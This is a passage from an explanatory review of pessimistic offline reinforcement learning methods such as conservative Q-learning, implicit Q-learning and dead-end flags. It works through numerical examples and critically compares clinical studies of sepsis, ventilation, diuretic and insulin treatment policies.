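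Counting is also hard when each patient is described by dozens of continuous measurements, because no two patients are quite alike, so every count is one. Researchers can group patients into clusters, as the AI Clinician did, or estimate the number of similar cases. Fujimoto and colleagues left this method out of their benchmark because a neural-network version would have needed estimated counts and many further design choices.

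### Conservative Q-learning, term by term

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) bans nothing and counts nothing. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the error that the network tries to reduce during training. In its most common form, the loss for one recorded decision is

α · [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec) ] + ½ · [ Q(s, a_rec) − target ]²

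Here a_rec is the treatment the clinician gave, the sum runs over all available treatments, and α sets the weight of the penalty.

The last term is ordinary Q-learning, with the reward plus the estimated value of the next state as the target. The first term, log Σ exp Q, is a soft version of the maximum. Reducing it lowers the values of all treatments, including those never given, and lowers the highest values most. The middle term has a minus sign, so reducing the loss raises the value of the treatment given in each record. Rare treatments get this increase much less often than common ones.

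For a single last decision, the three terms balance when

Q = recorded average − α · (p/b − 1)

Here b is the share of patients to whom clinicians gave the treatment, and p is the treatment's share of the soft maximum, exp Q / Σ exp Q. With α at 0.01, the values in the three-treatment example settle at 0.81 for A, 0.79 for B and 0.00 for C, so the system chooses A. With α at 0.1, they are 0.84, 0.49 and −1.60, which can no longer be read as survival probabilities because one is negative. For a treatment nobody gave, b is zero and no records offset the downward push on its value. If the values were stored in a table, that value would fall without limit, although a neural network will partly limit the fall by generalising from similar cases.

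Like BCQ, this penalty depends on the proportion of patients, not the count, so multiplying all the records by a thousand changes none of these values. Kumar and colleagues point out that a smaller α is enough to offset sampling error when there is more data, so an analyst who gets more records should lower α.

### From greedy maximisation to imitation

A second version of CQL penalises whatever the policy itself would choose, in place of the soft maximum. Kumar and colleagues prove that it finds the policy with the highest return in the recorded data, minus α times a measure of how far the policy departs from the clinicians. In each state that measure is

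D = Σ π(a) · ( π(a)/b(a) − 1 )

where π(a) is the probability that the policy chooses treatment a. Copying the clinicians exactly gives a D of zero. Always choosing A gives 0.10, always choosing B gives 10, and always choosing C gives 550.

Solving this for the three treatments shows what the weight does:

| Weight α | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 82.0% | 18.0% |
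| 0.01 | 80.9% | 17.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 89.8% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| Clinicians | 90.7% | 9.1% | 0.2% |

With a tiny weight, the policy relies on the outcomes of the four lucky patients, while with a large one it imitates the clinicians. The useful settings lie in between, but the formula doesn't determine them. They also depend on the scale of the reward. If survival is worth 100 instead of 1, α has to be 100 times larger to keep the same balance, so a weight that worked in one study won't necessarily work in another.

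*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies D as the Pearson chi-squared divergence, a standard statistical distance. It also reports that CQL did worse on two simulated robots as the share of random movements in otherwise expert data rose. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that the penalty pulls the policy towards the average behaviour in the records, including the bad actions.

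Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, worry that a strong penalty will favour a worse treatment if clinicians choose it often enough, as they may because of patients' preferences, lack of time or lack of experience. Nambiar and colleagues doubt that adjusting α alone can solve the problem when a few treatments dominate the data. They therefore resample the records before training, so that rare treatments appear more often and common ones less often. Resampling does not alter what happened to each patient, but it changes b, so CQL penalises the rare treatments less.

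But resampling adds no evidence. Fully balancing the three treatments would give each about 735 records, so each of C's four patients would appear about 184 times. CQL would then choose C again, because C would be as common in the data as the other treatments and all its patients survived. Nambiar and colleagues use a search to set the degree of balancing, which can avoid this extreme. Resampling makes sense when a treatment is rarer than the others but still has hundreds of records. It is risky when a treatment has only a few records, and the penalty can't distinguish the two cases after resampling.

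### Why a bound on the average does not protect each patient

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the value CQL assigns to a policy is no higher than the policy's true value. This result is much weaker than a guarantee of patient safety.

CQL's lower bound applies to an average over treatments. Without the term that raises the values of recorded treatments, CQL would underestimate every Q-value. Kumar and colleagues added that term because the estimates would be lower than necessary without it, and they acknowledge that it can make the values of common treatments too high. In the example with α at 0.1, A's value is 0.84 although only 80 percent of its patients survived. The bound for this form of CQL applies to a policy that spreads its choices according to the soft maximum, or nearly so. That policy has an estimated survival of 58 percent, below the 82 percent in the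 records. A system that always picks the highest value would give everyone A, and its survival estimate would be four points too high.

The bound also applies to an average over patients. Suppose 1,000 patients look alike in the records and 800 of them survive under the usual treatment. A new treatment raises the survival rate from 82 to 90 percent for 900 of them, but lowers it from 62 to 20 percent for the other 100, who have an unrecorded condition. Overall survival rises to 83 percent. An estimate of 80 percent would be a correct lower bound and the new policy would be better on average, even though 42 more patients in the smaller group would die.

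Even when the patients really are alike, a mean does not measure the worst outcomes. If 80 percent of them survive, the worst fifth of outcomes are all deaths, so a lower bound on the mean does not provide a lower bound on conditional value at risk (CVaR).

Kumar and colleagues also prove what they call safe policy improvement, which means that, with high probability, the new policy's average return is at least the clinicians' average minus an allowance ζ. The allowance grows when there are few records per state or when the policy departs far from clinicians' choices, and shrinks when the policy does better in the recorded data. "Safe" here means that the average is unlikely to be much worse. Like Jin and colleagues, they assume that the records contain whatever influenced both treatment and survival.

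### Learning only from recorded treatments

All the methods so far estimate values for treatments that clinicians didn't give in a particular case, then restrain those estimates. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021, avoids estimating such values. It learns a separate value V(s) for each state using only the treatments in the records, and uses V(s′) for the next state where ordinary Q-learning would take a maximum over all treatments.

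IQL fits V(s) as an expectile of the values of the recorded treatments. An expectile is an average that gives unequal weight to values above and below it. Errors for values above V(s) have weight τ, and errors for values below it have weight 1 − τ. (This τ is unrelated to the cut-off in BCQ.) At τ = 0.5, the expectile is the ordinary average, so V(s) estimates how well patients do under clinicians' usual decisions. IQL uses a higher τ, and as τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the highest value among the recorded treatments.

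For the three treatments, the value of the state would be:

| τ | Value of the state |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.802 |
| 0.9 | 0.811 |
| 0.99 | 0.832 |
| 0.999 | 0.930 |

Taking the maximum would give 1.00. At a setting of 0.9, C's four patients barely affect the result because 2,200 other records outweigh them, and a treatment that nobody received can't affect it at all. But at 0.999 the four lucky patients dominate again, so IQL also has a setting that moves the result from the clinicians' average to the greedy maximum.

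IQL turns these values into recommendations by training a policy to imitate the recorded treatments, giving more weight to those whose Q-value exceeds the value of the state. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, points out that the method has no explicit way to detect unfamiliar data. It can perform poorly when the records have gaps, and it may end up simply imitating the recorded treatments.

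### Using disagreement as a warning

Other methods try to measure uncertainty directly, for example by training several networks on the same data from different random starts, on the theory that their estimates will differ more where records are scarcer. Suppose five networks estimate the survival rate of an unfamiliar treatment as 0.95, 0.70, 1.00, 0.75 and 0.90, and that of a familiar one as 0.78, 0.80, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.82. The unfamiliar treatment has the higher average, 0.86 against 0.80. Subtracting ten times the variance from each average lowers the unfamiliar treatment to 0.73 but leaves the familiar one at about 0.80.

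BEAR, a method described in Fujimoto and colleagues' 2019 benchmark, subtracts the variance in this way and also keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Another method in the benchmark runs one network several times with parts switched off at random and takes the lowest estimate.

Model-based methods apply the same idea to forecasts of the patient's next state. They train a model to make these forecasts, train the policy on simulated patients, and reduce the reward wherever the forecast is uncertain. Model-based Offline Policy Optimization (MOPO), which Nambiar and colleagues list alongside CQL, is the best-known example. It can evaluate sequences of treatments that no single patient received, but small forecasting errors may grow as the simulation continues.

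However, agreement between the networks is only weak evidence that their predictions are right. All five learned from the same four patients on treatment C, so all five may predict that everyone on it survives. They could also make the same error when extrapolating to a treatment that no patient received. Kumar and colleagues say that methods of this kind had generally performed poorly offline because they need very accurate estimates of uncertainty.

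### Geometric pessimism

Wanjari's method, geometric pessimism, replaces disagreement with distance. It represents each recorded decision as a point whose coordinates are the patient's measurements and the treatment, and calculates the average distance to the ten nearest points. The 30 percent of records with the closest neighbours get no penalty. For the rest, the method measures how far the distance exceeds that threshold, in units of the typical spread. Call this excess U. The penalty is

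λ · (2 − 1.5/(1 + U)) · U

where λ is a weight the analyst sets. A record with U at 1 loses 1.25λ, and one with U at 4 loses 6.8λ, so the penalty rises somewhat faster than the distance.

The method subtracts this amount from the rewards in the records and then runs IQL as usual. Since the records don't change, it can calculate every penalty once before training, whereas CQL has to evaluate unrecorded treatments at every training step. This avoids substantial computation for a robot with endless possible movements, but little for a grid of 25 treatments, where CQL's sum has only 25 terms.

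Moving the penalty into the recorded rewards penalises about 70 percent of the decisions clinicians made. It doesn't act on unrecorded treatments, because IQL never evaluates them. Some of the penalised decisions are unusual because of the treatment, but others are unusual because of the patient. Someone with a rare combination of organ failures has distant neighbours in the data whatever treatment they receive. If all the treatments in such a state lose about the same amount, their ranking doesn't change, but the state looks worse and the system learns to avoid earlier treatments that lead to it. This is useful if poorly understood states are dangerous, but it could also steer patients away from a route to a good outcome merely because few patients took it.

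The distance between two treatments also depends on how the analyst codes them. If the 25 treatments are numbered from 1 to 25, number 5 is next to number 6, even though one may be the highest dose of a drug and the other no dose. If each treatment has a separate coordinate, all of them are equally far apart, so a small change in dose looks as unfamiliar as a large one.

Wanjari offers a proof that a distance penalty produces a lower bound on the true Q-value. The proof assumes that Q-values can't change faster than a fixed rate with distance from a recorded case, and that the estimates are nearly right for the recorded cases. The error at a new point then grows at most in proportion to the point's distance from the data, and a large enough penalty offsets it. But the proof subtracts the distance to the nearest record from the final Q-value, while the algorithm reduces the rewards by a different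 function of ten distances, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to the algorithm.

The assumptions are also doubtful for patients near death, whose survival may change abruptly with a small change in condition, as it does at the edge of the dead-end zone in LifeGate. The three-treatment example also casts doubt on the second assumption. C's four survivors are recorded cases, so their distance to the nearest record is zero and the penalty used in the proof would also be zero, although an estimate based on four patients can be badly wrong. The ten-neighbour rule does better because at least six of the neighbours must be patients who received a different treatment. But it still measures how unusual a decision was, which is only an indirect measure of how much can be learned about its outcome from the records.

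## How have pessimistic policies performed on clinical problems?

Depending on its settings, a pessimistic policy can range from acting on every value estimate as if it were accurate to copying clinicians. A clinical study should therefore show that the policy does better than imitating clinicians, as well as better than ordinary Q-learning. Imitation would also avoid unusual doses, and it needs no outcome data. The study should also show that the pessimistic policy leads to fewer bad outcomes, not just fewer unusual treatments. Researchers have tested such policies for sepsis, ventilation, diuretics and insulin, but all the studies below used old records or simulators, and none used a policy to treat a real patient.

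### Agreement with clinicians in sepsis

In *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies*, a 2021 workshop paper, Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues reported that a CQL policy was closer to physicians' choices than one from ordinary deep Q-learning. This was early evidence that CQL's penalty works as intended on hospital data, but it is weak evidence about survival. CQL raises the values of recorded treatments during training, so its policy would move towards clinicians' choices whether or not patients benefited.

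Wanjari used the same kind of data in 2026, with MIMIC-III records and the usual grid of 25 treatments. The comparison was between implicit Q-learning (IQL) and the same method with geometric pessimism, the penalty for decisions far from others in the data:

| | IQL | With geometric pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Same treatment as the clinician | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Same treatment in the last few steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
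| Deviation from the clinician's vasopressor dose | 0.496 | 0.572 |
| Deviation from the clinician's fluid dose | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Agreement on extreme doses | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Q-value advantage over the clinician | −0.017 | 0.014 |

The extra pessimism moved the policy further from clinicians on most of these measures. The vasopressor deviation rose by 15 percent, the fluid deviation more than doubled, and disagreement on extreme doses, which include no treatment and very high doses of both fluids and vasopressors, rose from 1.6 to 2.1 percent of cases. Wanjari argues that these are small, strategic departures within safe bounds, and that plain IQL was merely copying clinicians.

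The main evidence for improvement is the Q-value advantage, which is the network's value for the policy's choice minus its value for the clinician's. But training steers the policy towards treatments to which the network assigns high values, so a positive advantage mostly shows that the policy is consistent with its own network. Geometric pessimism also changes the rewards, so the two networks' values are not on the same scale.

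Wanjari also treats the higher agreement in the last few steps as a sign of safety. For patients who recovered, it might mean that the policy learned how to get patients to discharge. For those who died, it means only that the policy would have given the same final treatments, which could have been wrong or have followed a decision to stop trying to save the patient. The study does not estimate survival on the sepsis data. It also does not test a separate imitation policy on that data, so it is hard to judge whether simply copying clinicians would produce the same 68.7 percent agreement.

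Wanjari did include imitation in tests on three simulated robots, where researchers can run each policy and measure the result. On a scale where random movement scores 0 and an expert scores 100, imitation scored 28, 52 and 43. CQL scored 45, 83 and 78, and geometric pessimism 43, 99 and 82. Both pessimistic methods clearly beat imitation, but the records came from robots that were still learning, so imitation copied many bad movements. Trained clinicians presumably make fewer obvious mistakes, so pessimism may have less advantage over imitation in a hospital.

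### Choosing among clinician-like treatments

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared their policy with imitation on sepsis patients. They trained a language model to imitate clinicians' choices from the 25-treatment grid. At each four-hour step, the model generates eight suggestions, and a separate network trained in the style of IQL picks the one with the highest estimated value. The selection also favors suggestions on which the network's two value estimates roughly agree.

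The system can therefore choose only from the eight candidates the imitation model generates. A treatment that the model gives a 1 percent probability appears among those eight about 8 percent of the time, no matter how high a value the second network assigns it.

Pei and colleagues trained policies on data from 4,043 patients in MIMIC-III and tested them on 500 others, of whom 15.2 percent died. They estimated each policy's value with fitted Q evaluation, which predicts a policy's results using a learned value function, and with the doubly robust method, which corrects such predictions using recorded outcomes. They scored survival as 1 and death as −1, with a small discount for each step.

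| | Doubly robust estimate (95% interval) | Fitted Q estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 0.567 |
| Imitation alone | −0.108 (−0.367 to 1.411) | 0.583 |
| Imitation with selection | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 0.685 |

Only one of the two estimation methods, fitted Q, provides evidence that selection beat imitation, and the improvement it estimates exceeds the margin of error. The doubly robust estimate for imitation is too uncertain to be useful, because its interval runs from worse than even odds to above the highest possible value.

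The size of the apparent benefit is also a reason for caution. Stays in the test group averaged just under ten steps, so a policy would score about 0.92 if every patient survived a stay of that length. A score of 0.881 would correspond to a mortality of about 2 percent, which is hard to believe for a policy that controls only fluids and vasopressors. Without the preference for agreement between estimates, the score was 1.022, which is impossible. Pei and colleagues warn that their values are not changes in mortality, and that unmeasured clinical factors may affect the values.

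They also tested the system on 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, where it chose only among five vasopressor levels. They kept the language model unchanged but refit the other networks to local data. The doubly robust estimates were 0.330 for clinicians, 0.363 for imitation and 0.387 with selection. The difference between selection and clinicians was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so the policy may have been no better than clinicians.

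In another test on the MIMIC-III patients, Pei and colleagues let the second network choose freely from all 25 treatments. Its fitted Q estimate was about as high as when it chose from the eight suggestions. But the free policy departed so far from clinicians' choices that the doubly robust method had to cap 91.8 percent of the weights it uses to correct for the difference, compared with about 47 percent for the restricted policy. Staying closer to clinicians' choices made the restricted policy easier to check against the records, although this remained difficult.

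### Sepsis in a simulator

Researchers can avoid some of these estimation problems by running the policies on simulated patients. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this from MIMIC-III. They fitted a separate neural network to each patient's record, combining simplified physiological equations with corrections learned from the data. Each network simulates how six of that patient's measurements would respond to continuous doses of three treatments. The reward favours a low organ-failure score, based on SOFA, and penalises vasopressor use. The benchmark separately measures safety by how long blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, stays below 4 mmol/L.

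To produce training data, Wang and colleagues first let a separate policy for each patient practise in that patient's simulator. They then recorded five simulated stays of 96 hours under that policy, with 20 decisions per stay and small random changes to the doses. The offline methods saw only these recordings. One set of policies learned from recordings of the same patient they would treat, and another from recordings of 100 other patients. The table gives the average results for ten test patients:

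| | Same patient: final SOFA | Same patient: time with safe lactate | Other patients: final SOFA | Other patients: time with safe lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 7.81 | 83.7% | 9.34 | 78.8% |
| CQL | 6.55 | 99.0% | 6.98 | 84.1% |
| Guarded CQL | 5.82 | 99.9% | 7.06 | 89.6% |
| Policy that produced the data | 5.16 | 100% | | |

Guarded CQL adds a further penalty for decisions far from the centre of the data. In simulation, both pessimistic methods did better than ordinary deep Q-learning on organ failure and lactate, and they also chose more familiar doses. The advantage was more than two SOFA points when the policies learned from other patients, which is closer to how a hospital would use them. It was smaller in a second experiment with 15 training patients and 15 test patients, where the final scores were 9.77 for deep Q-learning, 9.08 for CQL and 8.87 for guarded CQL.

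None of these policies did as well as the one that produced the sepsis data. With recordings from the same patient, a perfect copy of that policy would have scored 5.16, higher than all three methods. Wang and colleagues did not include an imitation method in the offline comparison, so it isn't clear how closely one could copy the policy from five stays. The result is harder to predict for policies that learned from other patients, because an imitation method would have to combine 100 policies, each trained on a different patient.

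The source of the data also favours cautious methods. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary deep Q-learning departed furthest from the recorded decisions and guarded CQL stayed closest to them. Staying close works well when the records come from a policy trained at length in the same simulator. Clinicians have not had that kind of training, so imitating their decisions might help less.

In a second MedGym task, with synthetic patients who had acute low blood pressure, guarded CQL may have done slightly better than its teacher, a policy trained in each patient's simulator. When guarded CQL learned from recordings of the same patient, it kept mean arterial pressure at or above 65 mmHg for 86.1 percent of the time, compared with 77.8 percent for the teacher. The difference could be due to chance because results varied so much among the ten patients, and average lactate was marginally higher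 with guarded CQL. When guarded CQL learned from other patients, the figure was only 65.1 percent.

Researchers can test any policy in a simulator, but the simulated drug effects can be wrong. Each MedGym simulator learned these effects mostly from one patient's record, so any confounding by indication in that record carries over into the simulated outcomes. Wang and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test and advise against drawing direct conclusions about real treatment from it.

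### Ventilator settings and waking from anaesthesia

Trials have shown that some ventilator settings injure the lungs, so researchers can define a safe setting without reference to what clinicians usually do. Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues used such a definition in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained their system, DeepVent, with CQL on MIMIC-III records to recommend ventilator settings. The reward depended on survival to 90 days, with smaller intermediate rewards for improving vital signs.

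DeepVent recommended ventilator settings within the ranges supported by clinical trials more often than ordinary deep Q-learning did, and fitted Q evaluation rated its policy above the physicians' own. Staying within those ranges is a more meaningful standard of safety than resembling past practice, but it doesn't measure what happened to patients who received those settings. If clinicians mostly stayed within the ranges, a policy that imitated them would too, and the result would mainly show that CQL avoids a fault of ordinary Q-learning.

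A simpler ventilation problem arises at the end of surgery, when the patient starts to breathe again and the anaesthetist must decide when to stop assisting. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control*, trained a CQL system on data from 14,306 operations at a hospital in Seoul, setting aside 15 percent for testing. The system chose once per second whether to ventilate. It lost points for low blood oxygen, pauses in breathing, and large rises in heart rate, blood pressure or airway pressure.

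Lee and colleagues trained 300 models and kept the one with the best cautious estimate of its reward. They rescaled the rewards to run from −1 to 1. In the test operations, the 95 percent lower bound for the chosen model was 0.185, while the upper bound for clinicians was −0.406. In 406 operations at a second hospital, the corresponding bounds were 0.506 and 0.154. These are again fitted Q estimates. Because the study compared the model only with clinicians, it cannot show whether pessimism helped, or whether a model that imitated clinicians consistently, without their lapses of attention, would have done just as well.

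The longer clinicians departed from the model's advice, the longer patients tended to spend with low oxygen or an unstable heart rate or blood pressure. The correlation was 0.25 at the first hospital and 0.22 at the second. But waking took from 2 to 20 minutes, and a patient who takes longer to wake has more time for both disagreement and instability. Difficult patients may also force anaesthetists to depart from their usual practice. After correction for the number of outcomes tested, disagreement had no significant link with death within 30 days or with lung problems on X-rays.

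### Fewer deaths with loop diuretics?

Another group reported lower estimated mortality with a much simpler treatment decision. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, studied 36,570 stays at Michigan Medicine by patients who needed extra oxygen soon after admission. Loop diuretics make the kidneys remove fluid, which can relieve breathlessness caused by fluid in the lungs. The system decided once a day, for up to eight days, whether to give one. At the end of the stay or after eight days, whichever came first, it received a reward of 100 if the patient left hospital alive and −100 if the patient died.

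The system grouped patients' conditions into 60 states and used two forms of caution while learning. A batch constraint excluded treatments that clinicians rarely chose, and a second rule discouraged the policy from entering poorly documented parts of the data. After training, Lee and colleagues added a third safeguard, which left the decision to clinicians when the estimates showed little difference between giving the diuretic and withholding it. This applied to 36 of the 60 states. In another 22, the system recommended what most clinicians did. It went against the majority in only two states, where it always recommended the diuretic and clinicians had given it about 35 percent of the time.

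They trained the policy on stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019:

| | Stays | Mortality under clinicians | Estimated mortality under the policy | Reduction in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test stays | 6,805 | 6.2% | 5.7% | 0.5 (0.0 to 1.1) |
| Stays that included either of the two states | 2,152 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 2.8) |

The estimates correspond to about 35 fewer deaths across all test stays and 34 fewer in the smaller group. Almost all of the apparent benefit comes from patients who passed through the two states where the system's choice differed from the majority's. Elsewhere, following the majority's choice more consistently seems to have made little difference, even though it accounted for about half of the changed decisions. These comparisons are rough because both estimates are uncertain.

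This study comes closest to directly comparing a learned policy with imitation using deaths as the outcome. Its clinicians' policy gives the drug in each state as often as clinicians did, as an imitation policy for those states would. That policy's estimated mortality matched the recorded 6.2 percent. The learned policy's estimated mortality was lower in the smaller group, but across all test stays the interval for the difference just reaches zero.

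The advice also has more evidence behind it than advice about a rare sepsis dose would. Clinicians gave the diuretic on 1,022 of the 2,940 test days in the two states, so the data include many examples of both choices. Confounding by indication remains a concern. Patients in these states were older on average and had mild kidney impairment, and doctors may have withheld the drug from those whose kidneys looked worse in ways the 60 states did not capture. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call for prospective testing.

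The results also depended on the rest of the procedure. When the system no longer left unimportant decisions to clinicians, every policy differed too much from past practice to evaluate reliably. When the system did leave those decisions to clinicians but was developed with only one way of grouping patients and one division of the training data, the worst policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5 percent, higher than under clinicians. The batch constraint and the penalty for poorly documented situations were in place throughout, so the two together were not enough to rule out a bad policy.

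### Insulin, where the outcome is easy to measure

Insulin dosing is easier to simulate than sepsis because the dose affects blood glucose within hours and a sensor can measure the result. In *Offline reinforcement learning for safer blood glucose control in people with type 1 diabetes* (2023), Emerson, Guy and McConville tested batch-constrained Q-learning, CQL and a method that combines value learning with imitation. They ran the policies on 30 virtual patients in an established simulator of glucose and insulin.

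In simulated patients, offline learning raised the time spent in the healthy glucose range from 61.6 percent with the strongest existing method to 65.3 percent, or about 53 extra minutes a day, without causing more episodes of low glucose. Researchers judged safety by the patients' condition, which they observed directly instead of estimating it from other people's doses. The result still depends on the simulator, and the comparison was with other dosing algorithms, not with clinicians.

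### The studies compared

| Problem and study | Kind of evidence | Better than imitation? | What "safer" meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, Kaushik and colleagues | Retrospective | Not shown | Choices closer to physicians' |
| Sepsis, Wanjari | Retrospective | Not tested on patients' records | High agreement on extreme doses, though slightly lower than without the penalty |
| Sepsis, Pei and colleagues | Retrospective, two hospitals | Yes by one estimate at the first hospital, unclear at the second | Higher estimated survival |
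| Sepsis, Wang and colleagues | Simulator | Not tested, but worse than the policy that produced the data | Less organ failure and safer lactate |
| Ventilator settings, Kondrup and colleagues | Retrospective | Not shown | Settings within recommended ranges |
| Waking from anaesthesia, Lee and colleagues | Retrospective, two hospitals | Not tested, but higher estimated reward than clinicians | Fewer abnormal readings, by estimate |
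| Loop diuretics, Lee and colleagues | Retrospective | Probably for some patients, uncertain overall | Fewer deaths, by estimate |
| Insulin, Emerson and colleagues | Simulator | Not shown, but better than existing dosing methods | More time at healthy glucose levels, with no more episodes of low glucose |

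## What does staying close to clinicians give up, and can dead-end flags help?

Caution does harm when it rejects a less common treatment that is better. In the earlier example, 80 percent of 2,000 patients survived on treatment A and 82 percent of 200 survived on treatment B, and the cautious rule chose A. If those percentages are the true survival rates, choosing A leads to 20 more deaths for every 1,000 patients.

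The rule subtracts 1/√n from each survival rate, which leaves A with a score of 0.778. If A's count stays at 2,000, B would overtake it once B has about 557 records. If clinicians keep using both treatments in the same proportions, A's penalty shrinks too, so B needs about 1,170 records and the database has to grow nearly sixfold. If the hospital follows the rule and gives everyone A, B never gets another record and the rule keeps choosing A.

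B's lead may be luck. Given these records and no other reason to prefer either treatment, there is about a 76 percent chance that B is better, so B is the better choice when these are the only two options. Caution makes more sense when a system chooses among 25 treatments at each of 18 steps, because the treatment with the highest estimate will often be one whose patients were lucky.

### Patients with few records behind them

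Penalties for scarce data most affect patients who resemble few others. Suppose that, for a rare combination of illnesses, the records contain 100 patients who received A and ten who received B. If 80 of the 100 survived, A scores 0.70 after the penalty. Even if all ten patients on B survived, B would score only 0.684, and the rule would still choose A. In the larger group, the rule would choose B if its survival rate were about five percentage points higher than A's.

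The same arithmetic applies to a small hospital that trains a system on its own records. It could add records from larger hospitals, but their patients and habits may differ.

Patients also lose out when the best treatment for them is new. MIMIC-III ends in 2012, so a treatment that became common later will be rare or absent in it, however well it works. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), with its usual cut-off of 0.3, would exclude a new alternative to A until more than 600 similar patients had received it. A randomised trial might show which treatment is better long before then, but BCQ would not use the result unless its designers built it in.

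### When the usual treatment is the poor one

Nambiar and colleagues tested Conservative Q-learning (CQL) on type 2 diabetes treatment, where common practice often fell short of an outside standard. They used records of 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 patients in Singapore. At each visit, the doctor had 13 options, such as leaving the treatment alone, changing a dose or adding a drug. The target for HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over recent months, was 7 percent. Doctors left treatment unchanged at 51 percent of the visits where the patient's HbA1c was above the target. Patients' wishes may explain some of these decisions, but the researchers suspect that many reflect a lack of time or expertise.

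The table compares several policies. The estimated value is the expected score, with one point added for each visit followed by an on-target HbA1c, two subtracted for an episode of low blood glucose, and four subtracted for a complication or death. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across three training runs.

| | Same choice as the doctor | Intensified treatment when above target | Estimated value |
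|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% | −6.7 (3.5) |
| CQL, penalty weight 1 | 62.5% | 37.8% | 3.7 (1.0) |
| CQL, penalty weight 0.1 | 50.7% | 57.5% | 5.5 (1.0) |
| CQL with resampling | 41.3% | 76.1% | 5.7 (0.4) |
| Deep Q-learning | 1.5% | 97.5% | −3.1 (1.6) |

With the strong penalty, the policy intensified treatment slightly less often than doctors did, so it kept their habit of intensifying too rarely. Resampling the records so that all 13 options appeared equally often in training doubled the rate at which it intensified treatment.

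More intensification isn't always better, though. Ordinary deep Q-learning intensified treatment almost every time, and its estimated value was negative. The results also don't show that resampling was necessary. A penalty weight of 0.1 gave nearly the same estimated value as resampling, with a difference well within the variation between runs, although Nambiar and colleagues doubted that a weaker penalty alone could solve the problem.

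Resampling also relied heavily on a few records. The rarest option accounted for about 0.01 percent of visits, or roughly 130 in the whole registry, and each of its training records appeared 776 times on average after full balancing. The resampled policy broke some safety rules more often. One rule forbids starting a sulphonylurea, a type of glucose-lowering drug, in patients over 70. The resampled policy and deep Q-learning each broke it at 6.9 percent of the relevant visits, compared with 1.9 percent for doctors and 1.3 percent for CQL with the strong penalty.

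Nambiar and colleagues corrected this with a filter that removes forbidden drugs and picks the highest-valued option left. It makes sense to add such a filter to any of these methods, but it protects only against dangers that someone has already written down.

They also tried resampling on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, where it shifted recommendations towards higher doses of fluids and vasopressors. With survival scored as 1 and death as −1, the estimated value was 0.175 with the strong penalty, 0.203 with a weaker penalty and 0.210 with resampling. These differences are too small to rank the methods, because the standard deviations across three runs were as high as 0.075.

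The sepsis result is also harder to interpret because doctors have no agreed target dose to compare it with. Clinicians in the records most often chose the lowest dose range for both treatments. Nambiar and colleagues worry that a policy copying this choice will undertreat patients, but low doses may be right for those who are less ill. Resampling moves a policy away from common treatments whether they are good or bad, so someone has to know beforehand that common practice is the problem.

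### What each approach lets through

Dead-end flags don't depend directly on how common a treatment is, so they can sometimes catch a bad habit that a support constraint would preserve:

| | Harmful treatment | Helpful treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Common | A support constraint allows it. A dead-end flag can catch it. | A support constraint allows it. A flag should leave it alone, but may appear because the patients were very sick. |
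| Rare | A support constraint blocks it. Whether a flag appears depends on a guess. | A support constraint blocks it. Whether a flag appears depends on a guess. |

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 similar patients facing one last decision, clinicians gave 1,800 the usual treatment, and 70 percent survived. The other 200 received an alternative, and 88 percent survived. BCQ with a cut-off of 0.3 excludes the alternative because clinicians used it only 11 percent as often as the usual treatment, so its policy has to give the usual treatment. Accurate dead-end values would be −0.30 for the usual treatment and −0.12 for the alternative. Under the 2021 thresholds, only the usual treatment gets a red flag.

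A penalty based on the number of records would also get this case right, since the alternative scores 0.81 and the usual treatment 0.68. The failure is specific to methods that judge a treatment by its share of past decisions. The flag is useful only if the treatment caused the difference in survival, and confounding by indication could produce the same numbers.

The network has little data on rare treatments, so it has to extrapolate from other treatments or other patients. It may fail to flag a rare treatment that kills, or flag one that would save lives. When it doesn't flag a rare helpful treatment, clinicians can still use that treatment, but the system doesn't recommend it.

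Fatemi and colleagues object that most offline methods stay close to existing practice, and they argue that these methods cannot produce a reliable policy when clinicians have tried too few alternatives. This is a good argument for using flags against common harmful treatments, but it doesn't help with rare ones. Fatemi and colleagues concede that extrapolation is "likely still occurring" in their own networks, even though they use median values.

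They suggest replacing their training algorithm with a newer offline method, which could come from the family of methods they criticise. This is consistent with their criticism because a pessimistic method can estimate values without forcing anyone to follow common practice, but using one does change what a flag means.

### Pessimism inside the dead-end values

Lowering the value of rarely used treatments keeps a recommendation system from choosing them. In dead-end detection, a low value means danger, so the same penalty flags treatments as dangerous because they have few records.

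Suppose clinicians used five treatments in some state, each with a 10 percent risk of death, and never tried the other 20. If the penalty lowers the values of those 20 to −0.30, the median of all 25 values is also −0.30. The state then meets the death network's threshold for a red flag, even though every treatment with evidence looks fairly safe.

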